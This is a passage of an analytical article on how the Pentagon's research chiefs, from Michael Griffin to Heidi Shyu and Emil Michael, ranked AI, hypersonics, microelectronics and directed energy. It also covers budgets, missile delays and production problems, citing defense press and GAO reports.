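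The decision divided AI between two officials. Deasy was responsible for getting existing AI into use, while Griffin kept the research, most of it at DARPA. The agency's main AI effort was AI Next, a $2 billion campaign over several years. It was meant to improve today's AI, which mostly learns patterns from large amounts of data, and to explore systems that could adapt to new situations. DARPA called these the "second wave" and "third wave" of AI. Spread evenly over five years, the money would come to $400 million a year, about a ninth of DARPA's FY2020 request. The $2 billion was a substantial commitment, but less than a fifth of the five-year plan for hypersonics.

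### How much was Griffin's doing

Griffin can claim some credit for the growth in hypersonics. He said in April 2018 that he would reshape the FY2020 request, which came with a five-year hypersonics plan nearly twice the size of the previous one. The FY2021 request then raised hypersonics funding by another 23 percent, while the department's total budget grew by about 0.1 percent. He had also pressed publicly for faster testing, and by March 2019 the department was planning about 40 flight tests over the next few years.

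But others already wanted what Griffin was pushing for. The hypersonics money was largely for the services' own weapons: an Army missile launched from land, a Navy missile launched at sea and Air Force prototypes, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request* (2019). The Army had also chosen to cut or cancel 93 projects over five years to pay for the ones it considered most important. In Congress, Representative Mike Rogers, who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces, told Griffin at the April 2018 House hearing that hypersonic development had to speed up, before Griffin had mentioned it there. Without Griffin, the hypersonics budget would probably still have grown, though perhaps more slowly.

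Griffin's influence looks weaker where he had less support. He wanted lasers almost as much as missiles, but directed energy received a small fraction of the money. He argued for more early-stage research but lost, and his own part of the department took the cut. He expected to oversee the AI center, but Patrick Shanahan gave it to someone else.

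## What later research chiefs changed and what was delivered

Hypersonics stopped being the top priority while Griffin was still in office. On April 22, 2020, Mark Lewis, one of Griffin's directors, called microelectronics "our most important investment, right now" and put hypersonics second, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Microelectronics Bump Hypersonics as DOD's Top Tech Priority*. Lewis said hypersonics had dropped only because two years of effort had put it on a better course. He also thought the United States was in danger of losing its edge in chips, which go into almost every weapon.

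*Pentagon Reshuffles R&D Priorities*, published on June 5, 2020 in the National Defense Industrial Association's magazine, *National Defense*, also puts microelectronics first, but 5G was now second and hypersonics third. AI was one of eight other priorities listed "in no particular order".

Griffin and his deputy, Lisa Porter, did not leave for a job in the private sector until July 10, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's Research Chief and His Deputy Are Resigning* (2020), so the new order of priorities came from Griffin's own office. It also fits his August 2019 statement that he had moved microelectronics and 5G up.

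The Pentagon buys only about 2 percent of the world's chips, too few to steer the market. It had relied on "trusted foundries", factories it accredited to make military chips securely, and Lewis said this had left it two generations behind. He wanted a way to verify chips from factories the Pentagon did not trust, and his office was drawing up a plan to do so by 2023.

On June 22, 2020, James Faist, who ran the prototyping side of Griffin's organization, gave five priorities for the coming fiscal year, according to Defense Daily's *Electronic Warfare Dominance, Hypersonics Among Top Priorities In Fiscal 2021*. They included hypersonics but not AI or microelectronics. Faist was describing his own directorate's work, so he was not necessarily contradicting Lewis.

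Mark Esper, who became defense secretary in 2019, did put AI first, saying at his confirmation hearing that "different people put different things at number one" and that his was AI. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, quotes the remark but notes that a budget review under Esper called nuclear modernization "the highest modernization priority". The department's AI request also fell in FY2021, so Esper's preference did little for AI's budget.

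### From eleven priorities to fourteen

Heidi Shyu, President Biden's research chief, inherited a list of eleven technology priorities. In January 2022 she told reporters that she had hoped to "neck it down" but had "ballooned it instead", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI, Networks, Hypersonics Are the Pentagon's Top Research Priorities*. She said "trusted AI" and integrated networks were high on the new list. Defense Daily's *Shyu Finalizes DoD's Top 14 Technology Priorities* reported that the final list had 14.

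The fourteen were in three groups, which McKenzie (2025), in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*, sets out in full:

- **Seed areas of emerging opportunity:** biotechnology, quantum science, future wireless technology and advanced materials
- **Effective adoption areas:** trusted AI and autonomy, integrated networks, microelectronics, space, renewable energy, advanced computing and software, and human-machine interfaces
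- **Defense-specific areas:** directed energy, hypersonics, and integrated sensing and cyber

Shyu did not rank the groups against each other, but their headings placed AI among technologies for the military to adopt and hypersonics among those that only the military would want. This division matches the best argument for Griffin's ranking, which is that hypersonic missiles have no civilian market. Shyu also merged AI with autonomy, which Griffin had kept separate.

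### Michael's cut to six

In November 2025 Emil Michael, research chief in President Trump's second administration, cut the fourteen areas to six:

- applied AI
- biomanufacturing, which uses living cells to make materials such as lubricants and coatings
- contested logistics, meaning supply under enemy attack
- quantum and battlefield information dominance, which includes communicating and navigating when an enemy is jamming radio and GPS
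- scaled directed energy
- scaled hypersonics

"Scaled" means moving from prototypes and small demonstrations to mass production, according to Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics*. Michael's office chose the six partly because they suited "sprints" of 12 to 36 months. He left longer-term work to DARPA and basic research to universities.

"Fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all," Michael said. He had complained that August that each new chief added areas, so the list would eventually be endless. Griffin, who said "There has to be a first," also believed that setting priorities means putting some good things behind others. But Griffin kept a list of ten and put one technology at the top, while Michael shortened the list and did not rank it. An official with money for only one more program would have known which technology Griffin wanted, but could learn from Michael's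 list only to avoid renewable energy, not whether to choose AI or hypersonics.

Michael's cut was also smaller than it looks. His office said that it would keep investing in technologies outside the six and that no directors of the old areas would leave the organization. Several of those areas are now part of new ones. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the new list could be seen as "grouping some of the previous priorities under a single title" (*Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*).

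Of the eleven priorities at the end of Griffin's time, five still have an entry in some form: AI, quantum science, directed energy, hypersonics and, more narrowly, biotechnology. Of the other six, cyber and the successor to 5G went into the quantum and information entry, and networked command and control may follow them. Autonomy had already lost its separate entry under Shyu. Space and microelectronics don't clearly fit under any single entry, though microelectronics had been first five years earlier.

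Emil Michael's list of six technology areas is alphabetical, with AI first and hypersonics last, so its order is no better evidence of rank than the order on Griffin's website.

### The research chief gets the AI office

The way the Pentagon now organizes its AI work is better evidence that AI has gained importance. Breaking Defense reported that by November 2025 Michael directly controlled the Chief Digital and AI Office, the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He is therefore responsible for both AI research and getting AI into use, which the Pentagon had divided between two officials in Griffin's time.

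It should also make Michael's list more than advice, at least for AI. The former official who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine said that most of the directors for Griffin's priorities had "roadmaps, but not money", and that some of the people who controlled budgets "refused to execute" the roadmaps. The official also said there was an effort to give each director some budget authority, but Michael had not announced it.

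Any current total for AI would be hard to compare with the $841 million that the department requested for FY2021, because the category has changed. Shyu's version included autonomy, which had a separate FY2021 request twice as large. Michael's covers uses from office software to combat, and it may include parts of the old areas for advanced computing and human-machine interfaces. Reported AI spending could therefore multiply even if no program grew.

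### Hypersonics budgets

The hypersonics budget request rose from $3.2 billion in FY2021 to $6.9 billion in FY2025, then fell to $3.9 billion in FY2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The department gave no total for FY2027, but *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026) gives figures for the four main missiles.

| Missile | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
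|---|---|---|
| Army Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon ("Dark Eagle") | $983 million | $749 million |
| Navy Conventional Prompt Strike | $772 million | $2.1 billion |
| Air Force Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon | $496 million | $798 million |
| Air Force Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile | $838 million | $1.2 billion |

Together the four rise from about $3.1 billion to $4.8 billion. These sums are not comparable with the earlier totals, because they leave out other hypersonics research and defenses against hypersonic weapons. They also include more purchasing, such as $404 million in the FY2027 request for the Air Force's first purchase of its cruise missile. Hypersonics has kept its place in the budget, though no one now declares it the top priority.

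### Late missiles

Griffin expected the 40 or so flight tests in his March 2019 plan to bring hypersonic weapons into service years sooner. In 2020 his office aimed to start fielding them by 2023, according to National Defense.

The Army came closest. Its first Dark Eagle battery has four launchers and eight missiles. In January 2022 Shyu still expected the weapon to be operational in 2023. Judson (2025) reported in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* that all eight missiles would arrive by the end of 2025, but in March 2026 Frank Lozano, the general in charge, still said the battery was "very close" to having everything. In late November, about three years later than Shyu had expected, Lozano said, "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

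The Navy uses the same missile and is further behind. Shyu expected it to be operational in 2025. The Navy now plans to fire it from a Zumwalt-class destroyer in 2027 and to put it on submarines by the early 2030s, according to the 2026 weapons assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In a separate audit, GAO found the Navy 24 months behind in fitting out its three Zumwalt-class destroyers for the missile.

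The Air Force has two missiles of its own. Testing problems delayed its decision to buy the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon by a year, and purchases began in FY2026, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO*. Design delays led the Air Force to cut planned flight tests of the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile from seven to five. The Air Force also plans to buy more of these missiles before tests have shown that they can do everything they are supposed to do, which GAO warned could lead to expensive changes later.

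Griffin's figure of 40 tests is hard to check because he did not give an end date or say which programs counted. The pace he wanted did not last. The shared Army and Navy missile flew successfully in April 2025 and next in March 2026, a flight Liang counts as its third success. That gap is shorter than the 18-month wait Griffin had complained about in 2018, but long for a weapon that was supposed to be in service already.

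It's harder to say whether Griffin sped up delivery of the missiles, because he did not give the earlier schedule he said he was beating. A battery in 2026 might still be ahead of it. But the missiles were late by his own office's timetable and by Shyu's. He was right, though, to expect a working Chinese weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, China had deployed the DF-17, a hypersonic missile with a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers.

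### The trouble with production

Early flight tests exposed faults, as Griffin intended prototypes to do. The Army and Navy stopped making missiles until one had flown successfully, but the pause created a bottleneck. GAO reported that uneven demand made it hard for the contractor to keep the same people in the same jobs from one production run to the next. DefenseScoop reported that the factory also had "missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards" and that neither service had assessed whether industry was ready before production began.

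Griffin's approach was good for finding out whether a missile could fly, but it did less to show whether a factory could build it repeatedly. GAO also saw growing evidence that the Pentagon's rapid acquisition route, which all these programs have used, was not delivering usable weapons faster. One reason was that the services were using it for immature technology.

In July 2026 Lockheed Martin, the contractor, could build only six or seven of the shared missiles a year, against a target of 12 (DefenseScoop, 2026). At that rate, a year's output would not fill one Army battery, and the Navy needs missiles from the same production line.

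The Army's plans are far larger. In 2020 Lewis said that the military would need hundreds of hypersonic weapons and eventually thousands. Liang reports that the Army now intends to buy 4,500 of its missiles through FY2031 for $10.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. One currently costs roughly $39 million. Even at the target rate of 12 a year, making 4,500 would take 375 years. The Army must be counting on a completely different way of making them, or the figures will change.

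### Griffin's lasers

In April 2018, Griffin gave the Senate Armed Services Committee timelines for his three laser goals. If he failed to deliver the Army's 100-kilowatt weapon within a few years, he said, "you should ding me for that." The tanker's 300-kilowatt laser would take five or six years, or until 2023 or 2024, and the megawatt laser in space would take ten years. He said meeting these timelines depended on the government's willingness to "persist" and to stop paying for interesting ideas off the main line of development.

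A year later he was also promoting smaller weapons, including a 75-kilowatt laser on the Army's Stryker vehicle, according to Breaking Defense (2019). He said directed energy was less mature and less widely applicable than AI, though he had ranked it second. That ranking is odd unless he based it on military need and how much help each technology required.

The Army took up the idea of a 100-kilowatt laser. In July 2019 it was working with the Navy on a truck-mounted demonstrator to defend airfields and forward bases, according to *Laser weapons that pack greater punch coming to Army* (Lacdan, 2019). But in November 2025 Breaking Defense still described the Pentagon's laser and microwave weapons as "promising small-scale demonstrations". Griffin therefore probably missed his targets for the Army vehicle and the tanker, if the test is a weapon that troops can routinely use. He had told the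 senators that he would count missing the goal as a failure, but not a failed experiment in the desert.

The space laser is not due until 2028. It was the least likely of the three to be delivered, since it needed the most power and a decade of steady funding. Emil Michael has kept directed energy on his list of priorities, but he wants results "in the now, not in 15 years", and his sprints last three years at most.
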